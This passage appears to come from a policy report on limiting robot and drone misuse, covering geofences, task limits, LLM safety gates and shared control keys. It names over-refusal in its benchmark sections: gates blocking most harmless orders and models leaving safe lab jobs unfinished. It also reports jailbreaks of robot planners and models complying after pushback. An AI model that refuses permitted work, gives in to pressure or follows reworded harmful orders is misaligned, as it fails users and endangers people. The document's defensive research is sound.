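|---|---|---|---|
| Drones near US airports, full year | 1,674 (2024) | 1,859 (2025) | Up 11% |
| Drones near US airports, January to June | 1,023 (2025) | 919 (2026) | Down 10% |
| Drones over US wildfires | 125 (2018 to 2024 together) | 218 (2025) | About 12 times the earlier yearly average |
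| US crop-spraying operators with an unsafe drone encounter | 16% (2024) | 20% (2025) | Up 4 percentage points |
| Drones near 15 German airports, January to June | 101 (2025) | 166 (2026) | Up 64% |

The airport figures do not suggest that removing the fence caused a large increase in illegal flights. US sightings fell slightly, from 617 in the second quarter of 2025 to 601 in the second quarter of 2026. Magill's headline is correct that they nearly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but they rise every spring.

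The wildfire figures are the critics' best evidence, since sightings jumped in the year DJI stopped blocking its drones from flying over wildfires. But part of the jump may have come from fire crews watching more closely for drones after an accident four days before the change. On 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone struck a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and left a hole about 8 by 15 centimetres in its wing. The totals also depend on where the fires are, because a large fire near a city attracts more drones than one in a remote forest.

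Crop-spraying planes are a good comparison because they mostly fly over farmland, where DJI had few enforced zones to remove. Their operators also reported more encounters in 2025, but the share reporting them had already risen from 11% to 16% between 2023 and 2024, while DJI still enforced its American zones. Something other than DJI's decision was therefore increasing encounters, most likely the growing number of drones. Both German figures come from after January 2024, when DJI lifted enforcement in Germany, so that change cannot directly explain a rise between them.

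A reported sighting is also weak evidence that a drone was present. One report found by ABC7 New York describes a drone at 16,000 feet near Newark, far higher than ordinary consumer models fly. In 2017 the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobby pilots, analysed 1,270 FAA reports and found that the vast majority described only a sighting, according to General Aviation News (2017). The academy had an interest in that conclusion, but its objection is reasonable. The number of reports also rises when more people look for drones. At Gabreski airport on Long Island, the sheriff's office increased its monitoring in January 2025, the same month DJI stopped enforcing its location limits, as Newsday reports.

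Collisions would be better evidence, but there are too few to compare. The FAA knows of at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions in the United States from 2017 to April 2026.

None of these totals includes the number of flights, the make of each drone or the pilot's purpose. If flights grew by 30% while sightings grew by 11%, each flight became less likely to cause a report. A better test is possible in Europe, because DJI stopped enforcing its geofence there in stages. Researchers could compare incidents in Germany and Estonia from February to May 2024, when DJI had lifted enforcement in Germany but not yet in Estonia, if both countries recorded incidents in the same way throughout.

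### Careless pilots and smugglers

Individual cases are more useful than totals for seeing whom a geofence affects. Newsday obtained the sheriff's incident reports on illegal flights near Gabreski and found estate agents' photographers and hobbyists among those responsible. A geofence that blocked takeoff would probably have stopped many of them, as they had little reason to look for a way around it.

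A drone pilot in Los Angeles who wanted to see fire damage later pleaded guilty to flying unsafely. His lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofence, which did not stop him. According to DroneXL, a drone could enforce a new temporary zone only if it had connected to the internet before the flight to get the update. The case suggests that a geofence can make careless people less careful, because they assume the drone would block a forbidden flight.

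Location limits may not stop smugglers. Alleged drone deliveries to ten federal prisons began in September 2023, sixteen months before DJI lifted its geofencing in the United States, which was meant to cover prisons among other sites. The geofencing either did not apply to those drones or failed to stop them. By 2017, at least one company was selling modifications that removed DJI's geofencing, and smugglers can also avoid it by building a drone from parts.

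### Warnings in the EU, permissions in India

A 2019 European Union regulation requires many classes of new drone to have "geo-awareness", which means that the drone can load a map of restricted zones and warn the pilot of a likely breach. Makers may also block entry, but they don't have to. National authorities draw the zones, so the boundaries should match the law better than a company's own map. DJI began replacing its own geofence with these official maps in European countries whose maps met the technical standards. The warnings help pilots who want to obey the law, but they don't stop someone who enters a restricted zone on purpose, such as a smuggler flying to a prison.

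India planned a much stricter system called "no permission, no take-off". According to International Airport Review, owners would register once and then request permission through an app for every flight, which a government platform called Digital Sky would automatically grant or refuse. Only drones up to 250 grams were exempt. Aviation World's *Indian Drone Ecosystem* describes the permission as a signed and encrypted file without which the drone could not take off. This file resembles a signed mission that covers the place and time of a flight but not its purpose.

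For this to work, each drone's flight controller must be able to store the drone's digital identity securely, so that nobody can use one drone's permission on another. The first test flight took place in July 2020. Aviation World judged that the method was still far from ready for ordinary users to rely on.

In 2021 India's government relaxed its drone rules and postponed the lock that would stop drones from taking off without permission. The Press Information Bureau listed the lock among features "to be notified in future", with six months for the industry to comply, and Mondaq also reported that it would not take effect immediately. Its current status is unclear. *Drone Regulation* (Sarin, Irani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as operational through Digital Sky, but also lists it among features the government has the power to require. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's draft *Civil Drone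 (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025* would still leave the mandatory safety and security features to later notices, and would forbid anyone to tamper with them. Most likely, pilots request permission online for restricted zones, but no rule yet requires every drone to refuse take-off without it.

India's experience therefore provides no evidence on whether such permissions reduce misuse. It does show that a state must first get makers to change their hardware and run a server that every lawful flight depends on. Digital Sky permissions also give the state advance notice of where each person intends to fly, whereas a drone can check a stored map without sending that information to anyone.

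### Sweden's lorries

In April 2017 a man drove a hijacked lorry through a shopping street in Stockholm and killed five people. According to CLOSER's *New Research and Innovation Programme for Geofencing*, the Swedish government then asked its transport administration to work with Stockholm, Gothenburg and vehicle makers such as Volvo and Scania to demonstrate geofencing in cities. *Sweden's solution to vehicle rampage attacks* (Davies, 2018) describes the aim as slowing vehicles in certain areas and letting the authorities keep them out of others.

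This is a promising case for a location limit. The attacker had not built or bought the lorry, so a limit in its software would have applied to him, and he would have had little time to remove it. A lorry limited to 30 km/h could still hit people, but with a quarter of the energy it has at 60 km/h. However, SBS's *Sweden eyes tech to stop terror attacks* reported early on that legal hurdles remained, and the work later moved toward everyday traffic. In 2022, Oman Observer's *Can controlling vehicles make streets more climate-friendly?* covered the same research as a possible climate measure.

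*Successful results in trials with geofencing in Enköping* (2024), from the Swedish road research institute VTI, reports on a large trial with about a hundred vehicles, mostly city buses and lorries. Inside a geofenced zone, the system prevented drivers from using the accelerator to exceed a maximum speed. Drivers broadly accepted it but complained that it sometimes showed the wrong limit and could be slow to switch between zones. Speeds across the town did not change measurably, probably because the equipped vehicles made up only about 3% of traffic. Earlier studies suggest that as many as half of all vehicles may need the system before it has a significant effect.

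The trial tested the system with willing drivers rather than hijackers, and the drivers could disable it in an emergency. A driver needs that override to get out of danger, but a hijacker could use it too unless it required some form of identification. The 50% figure applies to average speeds in traffic, whereas a limit can stop an attack only if it is in the lorry that the attacker takes.

### Clearing driverless cars in California

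California uses location limits to keep driverless cars away from fires, crashes and other emergencies. Local emergency officials can send a maker an electronic boundary, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The maker must direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes of receiving the message, and may not send others in. If cars violate the restriction, the department can restrict or suspend the maker's permit. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

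The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records an objection that the draft went further than the underlying law. The department then reworded its definition so that a maker must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. The maker apparently has two minutes to give the order, not to get every car out. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in that time. A two-minute delay is acceptable for clearing a street before more fire engines arrive, but much too long for stopping somebody using a car as a weapon.

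The scheme has an advantage over DJI's wildfire zones, which depended on a connection before take-off. A driverless fleet is already in regular contact with its maker, so a new boundary can reach cars that are on the road. Makers have to check who sent it, because someone who could forge these messages could keep driverless taxis out of a neighbourhood or clear them from a street.

### The Zhangjiang electronic fence

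The Chinese innovation centre that announced the robot identity code and the black box in Zhangjiang in June 2026 also presented a third scheme, an electronic fence that would apply location limits directly to humanoids. The fence is still only a plan, and Chen's report doesn't explain who would draw the boundaries, how a robot would find its position indoors, or whether it would warn, stop or turn back. The centre also announced a demonstration area for managing robots from production to retirement. If it tries the fence there, the most useful results to publish would be how often robots stop wrongly and how many fall when they do.

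### Rescue crews, inspectors and old maps

The people who most need to enter a restricted area are often responding to an emergency there. A Colorado guide for public safety agencies, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, included a model letter for agencies to send to DJI, confirming, among other things, that federally certified pilots would fly the drones. An agency could do this in advance for its own fleet, but a neighbouring fire brigade that brought a borrowed drone to search a river for a missing person might have had to wait for it to be unlocked.

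Similarly, a drone may block an engineer from inspecting runway lights even though the airport wants the flight and the regulator has approved it. DJI acknowledged that requiring its own approval as well could mean missed opportunities, and it called delays to lifesaving work "simply unacceptable". These problems arose largely because the FAA and DJI did not share their decisions. If the drone had accepted the FAA's digital approval, operators would not have needed to apply to DJI too, and DJI could have kept the geofence.

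An official in charge of a rescue could also open a zone to specific drones with a message as fast as those used to clear cars in California. Someone with a stolen login could abuse this exception, as they could emergency "break-glass" access to hospital records, so it should expire within hours and leave a record.

Wrong boundaries can keep a robot out of places it should enter or let it into places it shouldn't. DJI's old zones differed from the FAA's map, which confused pilots about where they could fly. The Swedish drivers saw the wrong speed limits. In the hospital, if builders turned a storeroom into a treatment room, the robot would not deliver medicines there until someone updated its map. It might also keep using a corridor that now leads to a public entrance, because the map still marks the corridor as a staff area. Somebody has to update the map whenever the building changes, and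 the robot should stop relying on a map that nobody has confirmed for months.

A location limit can also protect the maker's business instead of the public. For example, software on Polish trains allegedly locked them when they were in rival repairers' workshops.

### A fence around the hospital

Of the five misusers, the porter who sends morphine to the car park is the easiest to stop with a location limit. The robot's ordinary work never takes it outdoors, so the hospital can set the boundary at the exit with little disruption. If the robot has to leave during an evacuation, staff can allow a supervised exception. But the limit doesn't stop a porter who meets an accomplice in a public corridor, because the robot never crosses the boundary.

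A geofence around the whole building would not stop a planted notice from redirecting a robot carrying a tray from ward 4 to ward 5, since both wards are inside. Only a boundary set for that particular job, such as the allowed places in a signed mission, would keep the robot out of the wrong ward.

A stolen robot should stop working wherever its surroundings don't match the hospital's map, at least until the thief replaces its computer. Unlike a remote stop command, this limit needs no outside signal. A visitor who takes an unlocked tablet could still send the robot anywhere the nurse could, although the hospital could bar the robot from the wards at night except for scheduled rounds.

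A geofence also constrains a remote intruder who sends the robot false orders, provided that the location check runs on the robot, in software below the planner. If the maker's cloud service can replace the map without a separate signature, an intruder who controls the service can redraw the boundary.

Hospital managers draw the map themselves, so it does not restrain them. Only a boundary set by someone else can restrain an owner, and it covers only places where the robot has no legitimate reason to be. If the street in Cologne had been closed to humanoids, the two young men could not have taken one there without altering its software. But that rule would also have kept every law-abiding owner's robot off the street, and it would not protect people whom a robot touches where it is allowed to be.

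## Can a robot be limited to harmless tasks?

A robot can assault someone in a place where it is allowed to be, so some limits have to apply to what it does there. Such limits work fairly well for a robot with a narrow job, such as carrying trays. They are much harder to apply to a general-purpose robot, because many harmful jobs involve the same objects and movements as useful ones.

Task restrictions range from caps on the motors to an AI model's judgement about an order. Motor caps apply regardless of the robot's purpose. An AI model can consider the circumstances, but its judgement is wrong more often.

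### Caps on strength, speed and tools

The simplest restriction is to build a robot that cannot hit very hard. 1X's product page for its home humanoid, *NEO*, lists a weight of 30 kg, an arm payload of 8 kg and a soft body with no joints that could pinch a finger. It also gives a head injury score below 250. US car crash tests use the same type of score and allow up to 700 for an average-sized man.

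Speed matters more than weight, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of speed. NEO weighs 30 kg and walks at 1.4 metres per second, so it has about 29 joules of energy when walking. At its top running speed of 6.2 metres per second, it has about 577 joules, nearly 20 times as much. A maker could therefore remove most of the danger from a deliberate collision by disabling running indoors.

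Other humanoids may be much more dangerous. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

A force cap applies to every user, including an owner who means harm, but some harm takes very little force. The robot in Cologne could have groped the girl under any reasonable force cap. A soft hand can hold a kitchen knife, and a head injury score does not measure cuts. A maker can design the arm to power only approved attachments, which keeps a motorised saw off it, but the gripper can still pick up ordinary objects.

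Caps also limit useful work. A robot strong enough to help somebody up from the floor is strong enough to hold them down.

### Job lists and licences

A maker can instead give the robot a fixed list of jobs. The hospital's delivery robot might accept only "fetch", "deliver" and "return to base". Such a list is easy to check, and a user cannot add a job to it by rewording a request. But someone could use "deliver" to steal morphine as well as to bring patients their medicine, so the list needs further limits on what the robot delivers and where.

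Limiting a home robot to a short list of tasks removes much of the reason to buy one. 1X's NEO works on its own by default, but the owner can schedule a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely through a chore it can't do alone. The Expert can recognise a harmful request that software might miss, but is also a stranger who can see through the robot's cameras and could misuse it. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a phone app and a virtual reality headset. A list of permitted chores would do little to prevent misuse in that mode, because the owner chooses each movement.

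Makers could also restrict riskier features to people with training or a licence. For example, a robot might be locked out of using a chainsaw until its operator presents a signed certificate from a forestry course. This suits occasional, specialised work and would keep a teenager from using the feature on impulse. But it wouldn't stop a trained person who means harm, and it would delay a farmer without a certificate who urgently needs to clear a fallen tree.

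### How RoboGuard checks a plan

A safety gate can judge each plan in its surroundings instead of allowing or forbidding whole types of job. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe and test, works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general rules in plain language and describes the commands the robot can carry out. The researchers used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
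2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places, the routes between them, and the objects and people it finds.
3. A language model separate from the planner applies each rule to the map and writes precise conditions. It never receives the user's words, so a cleverly phrased order cannot influence it directly.
4. A conventional program checks the planner's proposed steps against those conditions.

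In the hospital, the third step might produce these conditions.

| General rule | What is on the map | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Do not physically harm anyone | A fire exit off corridor 2 | Never park at the fire exit |
| Respect privacy | A patient in bathroom 3 | Never enter bathroom 3 |
| Avoid potentially hazardous areas | A wet floor by the stairs | Never drive to the stairs |

RoboGuard writes the conditions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, never or eventually. The first condition could be written as

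φ₁ = G ¬goto(fire exit),

where G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". A plan must satisfy all the conditions together:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃.

To check a plan, the program converts φ_safe into a diagram of states, and each step of the plan moves from one state to the next. "Go to the pharmacy, go to ward 4" ends in an acceptable state, so the robot carries it out unchanged. "Go to corridor 2, go to the fire exit" ends in an unacceptable one, so RoboGuard replaces the plan with the safety conditions, and the planner can try again under those conditions. If the nurse's order was legitimate but the planner's route crossed the wet floor, a second plan can deliver the tray through another corridor.

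Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program never passes a plan that breaks the conditions. RoboGuard's failures came from the conditions themselves, which the proof doesn't show to be right. In some tests, for example, it had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, because there is no condition to protect the patient in bathroom 3 if the robot hasn't detected them.

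### What the tests found

The researchers wrote 70 harmful orders, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They tried each in three simulated settings. The unprotected planner complied 1.3% of the time when the orders were worded bluntly and 92.3% of the time after an automated method reworded them. RoboGuard reduced the latter figure to 2.3%. Attackers who could inspect RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time.

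RoboGuard blocked all 35 reworded harmful orders given to a real wheeled robot. In one trial, somebody told the robot to find a person and drive into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because there was nobody on the map. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new condition and stopped the robot from approaching them.

All ten safe tasks also went ahead, both in simulation and on the real robot. This is encouraging, but ten tasks are too few to detect a false-block rate of one or two in a hundred, which matters a great deal when robots receive many orders.

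A later comparison found RoboGuard less effective. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six gates in simulated homes. The tests used 300 harmless household orders and 300 harmful ones, which the researchers disguised in several ways. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. For gates tested in several versions, it shows the version that reads the order as text before planning starts.

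| Gate | What it checks | Harmful orders that led to harm | Harmless orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 42% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 32% | 4% |
| MADRA | The order, by a debate between AI models | 25% | 6% |
| RoboGuard | The whole plan, by conditions based on the scene | 24% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | The order, by a trained classifier | 18% | 3% |
| EMBGuard | The order, by a classifier trained on physical hazards | 17% | 18% |
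| RoboSafe | Each action, by rules that an AI model writes | 15% | 75% |

With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard cut the share of orders that led to harm from 48% to 24%. One likely reason for the weaker result is that RoboGuard's three rules suit a robot driving around a building, while the new tests involved hazards such as fire, poisoning and electric shock. RoboSafe cut harm to 6% with the same planner, but it also blocked 91% of harmless orders, and the robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a gate.

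Gates also take time. With GPT-4o, RoboGuard's own checks took an average of 7.6 seconds per safe task and RoboSafe's took 22.8 seconds, while AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time. An eight-second delay is acceptable on a medicine round but too long for a robot that has to catch a falling patient.

Fixed rules are fast but can be wrong in context. *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark of household help, discusses a rule that the water valve must close when a leak sensor is wet. In some of the benchmark's tasks, the sensor is wet because of a spill or a fault, and the robot fails the task if it closes the valve.

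### Judging a whole job

A series of acceptable actions can add up to a dangerous plan. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. A gate such as *EMBGuard* (2026), which checks one action at a time, may allow both steps. PlanGuard checks the whole plan along with a picture of the room. It classified about 87% of plans correctly on test sets that were half safe and half unsafe. That could help a planner avoid accidents, but one error in roughly every eight plans is far too many for a gate that blocks work automatically.

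Other benchmarks count a job as a success only if the robot finishes it safely. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI models household jobs averaging about 21 steps, in scenes with an average of 12 possible hazards. Gemini 3 Pro produced a safe and successful plan 78% of the time, and no other model reached 65%. When asked about single actions, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99% of the unsafe ones but also called 23% of the safe ones unsafe. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that robots often broke safety rules even while completing a task, so a high success rate does not show that a robot works safely.

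These benchmarks mostly measure whether a planner avoids hazards, not whether it refuses to help someone cause one deliberately. They are still useful for judging task limits, because a model that can't recognise a dangerous plan is unlikely to refuse an order to carry it out.

### When the AI model itself refuses

One limit relies on the robot's planner to refuse harmful orders. Early household planners rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions in one benchmark, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Newer models recognise hazards much better but do not always act on what they recognise.

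Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a small robot arm and gave it harmful orders such as "put the knife in the toy basket". The model attempted the job in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. The control software limited the arm's speed and range but did not check whether the arm should do the job. When Grover asked the same model that question, with the pictures from the start of each trial, it declined all 15 harmful orders and accepted 15 harmless ones. The check requires only one extra question to the model, but Grover tested it on recorded pictures and with orders that named the danger openly.

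*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six AI models on a harder problem, orders that sound harmless but are dangerous in the situation. For instance, an operator might ask a laboratory robot to put a sample in a fridge when the records show that the sample is *Salmonella* and the fridge is only for reagents. Across all six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% when Alt described the situation in a chat to 47% when the model controlled a simulated arm. The three models with openly available weights accounted for the increase.

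GPT-6 Astra did much better here than in Grover's trials, acting unsafely in at most 10% of cases, possibly because Alt's software let the model speak to the operator or stop, while Grover's let it stop only for goals that the robot could not achieve. But GPT-6 Astra also left 28% of the harmless jobs in the simulator unfinished, though the simulated arm caused some of these failures. Still, every model in the simulator either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the dangerous cases or left at least a fifth of the harmless jobs unfinished.

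### The mechanic and the arsonist

A robot carrying a can of fuel across a yard makes the same movements for a mechanic as for an arsonist. No camera or force sensor can detect what the person intends to do with the fuel.

A gate can take the robot's surroundings into account. For example, carrying fuel into a bedroom at night is more suspicious than carrying it into a garage. This helps when the harmful task looks unusual, but an arsonist could have the robot carry fuel into their own garage, which would look ordinary.

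Someone can also split a harmful job into harmless orders. PlanGuard could connect the burner with the napkins because both were in one plan. It would be much less likely to do so if the orders came on different days or went to different robots, or if the person did the last step by hand. A gate could look for patterns across past orders, but it would then have to store and analyse everything a household asks its robot to do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that a checker that predicts a plan's outcome can be confident and wrong, so a dangerous plan may appear to have passed a safety test.

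Task limits work best on robots with few legitimate jobs. A hospital can bar its delivery robot from carrying fuel cans without inconveniencing anybody, but the same ban on a robot made for garages, farms and homes would block legitimate work.

### Ten harmful requests in a million

Imagine that robots receive a million requests, ten of which are harmful. A gate catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It stops 9.5 harmful requests, or about ten, and

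0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

legitimate ones. Only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful, roughly the same ratio as in the earlier example of 10,000 robots.

Raising the detection rate hardly changes the share of blocked requests that are harmful, because there are only ten harmful requests to catch. Reducing false blocks would raise that share much more. For half of all blocked requests to be harmful, the gate could wrongly block only about one legitimate request in 100,000. The lowest false-block rate in Wang and colleagues' comparison was 1.67%, which would mean 16,700 wrongly blocked requests in a million.

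The figure of ten harmful requests per million is invented. If misuse were a hundred times more common, the same gate would stop 950 harmful requests along with 10,000 legitimate ones, and would be easier to justify.

### Asking instead of refusing

A gate can require confirmation before it allows a suspicious job. If confirming takes each of the 10,000 legitimate users ten seconds, they spend about 28 hours in total. If the gate refuses the job instead and each user needs ten minutes to do it by hand, they spend about 1,667 hours, and some can't do it by hand at all.

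Asking for confirmation doesn't stop an arsonist who is holding the operator's tablet, because he can confirm his own request. Suppose that four of ten harmful requests come from planted notices or remote intruders, and six from people holding the tablet. If the robot sends its question to the tablet, the operator can reject nearly all of the first four, since they never gave those orders, but the people who made the other six will tap "yes". Confirmation then stops only about four of the ten requests, although each confirmation leaves a record.

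The question could instead go to a second person, such as the ward sister. She could catch some of the remaining six, but she would see about a thousand legitimate requests for each harmful one, and most people would soon approve requests without reading them.

The gate's effectiveness also depends on which answers it accepts. In Alt's tests, a scripted operator pushed back whenever a model declined. When a model then complied, it did so after the first reassurance 74% of the time, although the operator had said nothing to show that they understood the hazard. In the simulator, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did the dangerous job on the original order in 2 of 220 cases and after pushback in 54 more. The two OpenAI models never complied after pushback in 1,131 attempts.

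Alt recommends that an override name the specific hazard and that makers set rules for who may give one. Asking "This fridge is for reagents and the sample is *Salmonella*. Store it here?" helps an operator notice an honest mistake better than asking "Are you sure?", but it won't stop someone who intends harm.

A sensible design would ask the operator about jobs whose effects people can undo and refuse only a short list of seriously harmful ones, such as driving into a person. Users also need to know why an order was refused. Chepuri and Srivastava's authorisation gate returns a reason code with each rejection, so an honest operator can correct the order.

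### Carers, researchers and disabled users

Makers also use contracts to limit what robots may be used for, as with the bans on arming them. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), NEO is for "personal, domestic use only", and buyers may not resell or distribute it. A disabled person could use it at home, but a care home or a university laboratory could not use it. It is less clear whether a paid carer could use a client's NEO for their work. The terms describe no technical lock to enforce this restriction, so it mainly affects people who read and follow the contract.

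Researchers also lose time to cautious software. GPT-6 Astra left 41% of Alt's harmless laboratory jobs unfinished, compared with 6% of the household ones. In many of these cases, the robot stopped to ask where to empty a harmless liquid. A chemist beside the robot can answer in seconds, but a robot working overnight would have to wait until morning.

False blocks could harm disabled users most, because they often need help with the objects a gate is likely to restrict: razors, kettles, kitchen knives and strong medicines. If a robot wrongly refuses to chop vegetables, a user who can't do it by hand may go without dinner rather than just lose a few minutes. Some users can't reach a touchscreen to confirm a task. 1X's human Experts work at scheduled times, which doesn't help someone who needs a drink of water at three in the morning. According to Merritt (2026), NEO costs $20,000 or $499 a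 month, so a household that finds its robot too restrictive may not be able to afford another.

A maker could let these users permanently switch on specific jobs, such as shaving, after they talk with a trained adviser. An abusive relative could misuse that permission, but the user would not have to justify an ordinary need every day.

### Task limits on the hospital's robot

The delivery robot is a good candidate for task limits because it does only one kind of work. The table is based on a delivery robot with a speed cap, a short list of jobs and a safety gate like RoboGuard.

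| Misuser | Example | Would the limits stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Porter with a valid login | Takes morphine to the car park | Probably not, because the trip endangers nobody on the way |
| Visitor with an unlocked tablet | Parks the robot across a fire exit | Probably, if the exit is on the map |
| Remote intruder | Drives the robot at a patient | Yes, if the intruder cannot bypass the gate, and a speed cap reduces the injury |
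| Person who plants a notice | Redirects medicines to the wrong ward | Probably not, because the wrong ward is a safe place to drive to |
| Managers who own the robot | Film a staff meeting | Only if somebody else controls the privacy rule |

The safety gate does not stop the porter or the planted notice because it does not check whether anyone authorised the trip. Signed missions are meant to provide that check. But a privacy rule could stop a nurse from filming a patient in the bathroom with the robot, which login checks and location limits may miss.

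Managers who configure the gate can change it before the staff meeting, just as they can change the robot's map. If the maker signs the rules instead, the hospital has to ask the maker whenever a patient needs an exception.

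## Who should hold the keys?

Signed missions, stop orders, logs, maps and task limits all depend on a key, and whoever holds it has power over a machine that other people own or rely on. The holder could be the maker, the owner, a public authority, or several parties who must agree.

### Four arrangements

| Who holds the keys | Restrains best | Main danger | If the holder disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
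| The maker alone | Owners and thieves | The maker uses the keys against its customers, or an intruder takes over every robot | Every robot of that make may stop working |
| The owner alone | The maker and the state | The owner lifts any limit at will | One owner's robots are stuck |
| A public authority alone | Owners and makers | Mistaken or political orders, and slow answers | Unlikely, but the office may be shut at night |
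| Several parties who must agree | Any one of them acting alone | Too few answer in an emergency, or they collude | The others carry on if enough remain |

Suppose a maker has sold robots to 1,000 hospitals, and any key holder has a 5% chance of being compromised. If each hospital holds its own key, an average of 50 hospitals will be exposed. If the maker holds one key for all of them, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that no hospital is exposed and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are. A health service could cope with losing robots at 50 hospitals much more easily than with a national shutdown.

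Several parties can share one key without any one of them having it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this with simple geometry. Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The hospital receives the point (1, 10), the maker (2, 13) and a regulator (3, 16). Any two of them can combine their points to find the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, 7. A single point could lie on a line through any key, so its holder learns nothing about the real one. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.

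But the whole key exists on some computer whenever two holders combine their points. A threshold signature avoids this by letting the holders sign jointly without assembling the key. Chepuri and Srivastava allow either a threshold signature or separate signatures for risky robot actions. Their guarantee holds only while an attacker controls fewer approvers than the rule requires.

### The arithmetic of three holders

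Suppose the hospital, the maker and a regulator each hold a key. Each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, so that an intruder or a dishonest insider can use its key, and a 5% chance of being unreachable when needed. All these chances are independent, and the figures are invented.

If any one holder may act, abuse is possible whenever at least one of them is compromised:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

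Nobody can act only if all three are unreachable, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

If two must agree, abuse requires two or three compromised holders:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%.

The same sum gives the chance that too few holders are reachable.

| Rule | Abuse is possible | Too few can act |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
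| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree is better than relying on a single holder on both counts. Whether it is also better than letting any one of the three act alone depends on what the key does. Any one holder should be able to stop a robot, because when it is driving at a patient, failing to stop it is usually much worse than stopping it by mistake. Restarting a stopped robot, lifting a limit or replacing the safety software should require two holders, because these actions can usually wait an hour and a wrong decision can put a dangerous machine back among people.

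Letting any one holder stop the robot carries the 14.3% risk of a wrong stop, which could delay blood on its way to an operating theatre. If a compromised holder then refuses to agree to a restart, the other two must both be reachable, which they will be in about 90% of cases (0.95²). Otherwise, the robot stays where it is until both can be reached. One way to limit the harm is to let a lone holder's stop lapse after an hour unless a second holder confirms it, and to refuse another lone stop from the same holder until the others have investigated. In a real attack on a patient, a second holder would normally confirm the stop within the hour.

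The weakest assumption is that the three holders fail independently. They might use the same cloud login service or the same flawed software, or one government might be able to give orders to all of them. Adding a 1% chance of an event that compromises all three at once raises the chance of abuse from 0.7% to 1.7% under the two-out-of-three rule. If all three must agree, the chance rises from 0.0125% to just over 1%, about eighty times as much. If the holders always fail together, the chance of abuse is 5% under every rule, the same as with a single holder.

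Key holders can also become unreachable at the same time, on a public holiday or when the hospital's network fails. A hospital choosing its key holders should therefore consider what they have in common, which may matter more than how well each one guards its key.

### The Polish trains

The best-documented dispute over a maker's power to immobilise machines involves eleven Impuls trains that the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered in 2017 to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway. When the trains needed a major inspection in 2021, Newag bid for the work but lost to an independent workshop, SPS Mieczkowski.

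SPS could not get the trains to run afterwards and found no sign of an error. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023), the railway charged SPS penalties that reached 2 million zloty (€462,000). The railway concluded that SPS lacked the know-how and sent the trains to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found that they worked.

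SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to analyse the software. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes the locking conditions they reported. Some trains locked when their GPS position fell inside areas that covered independent workshops. Standing still for more than 21 days, which can easily happen during a long inspection, could also lock a train. One train locked itself every year on 21 November and 21 December and recovered on the first of the next month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

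The researchers also reported finding code that could cut a train's power and break its compressor (404 Media, *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*). They said they were "100% certain" of their findings. Poland's national computer emergency team judged their technical reports credible, according to a letter from the infrastructure ministry to parliament (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025).

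Dragon Sector unlocked trains by changing stored settings. It did not change the program, because a new version would have needed full certification before the trains could legally run. It therefore did not fix the train that locked by date.

In its white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Are Polish Railways Safe?", 2025), Newag denies that it ever built in anything to cause breakdowns or to keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance is about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It says that neither the railway nor SPS ever obtained a licence for the control software, and that SPS hired hackers instead of asking for one. It also says that interfering with a train's control system endangers passengers.

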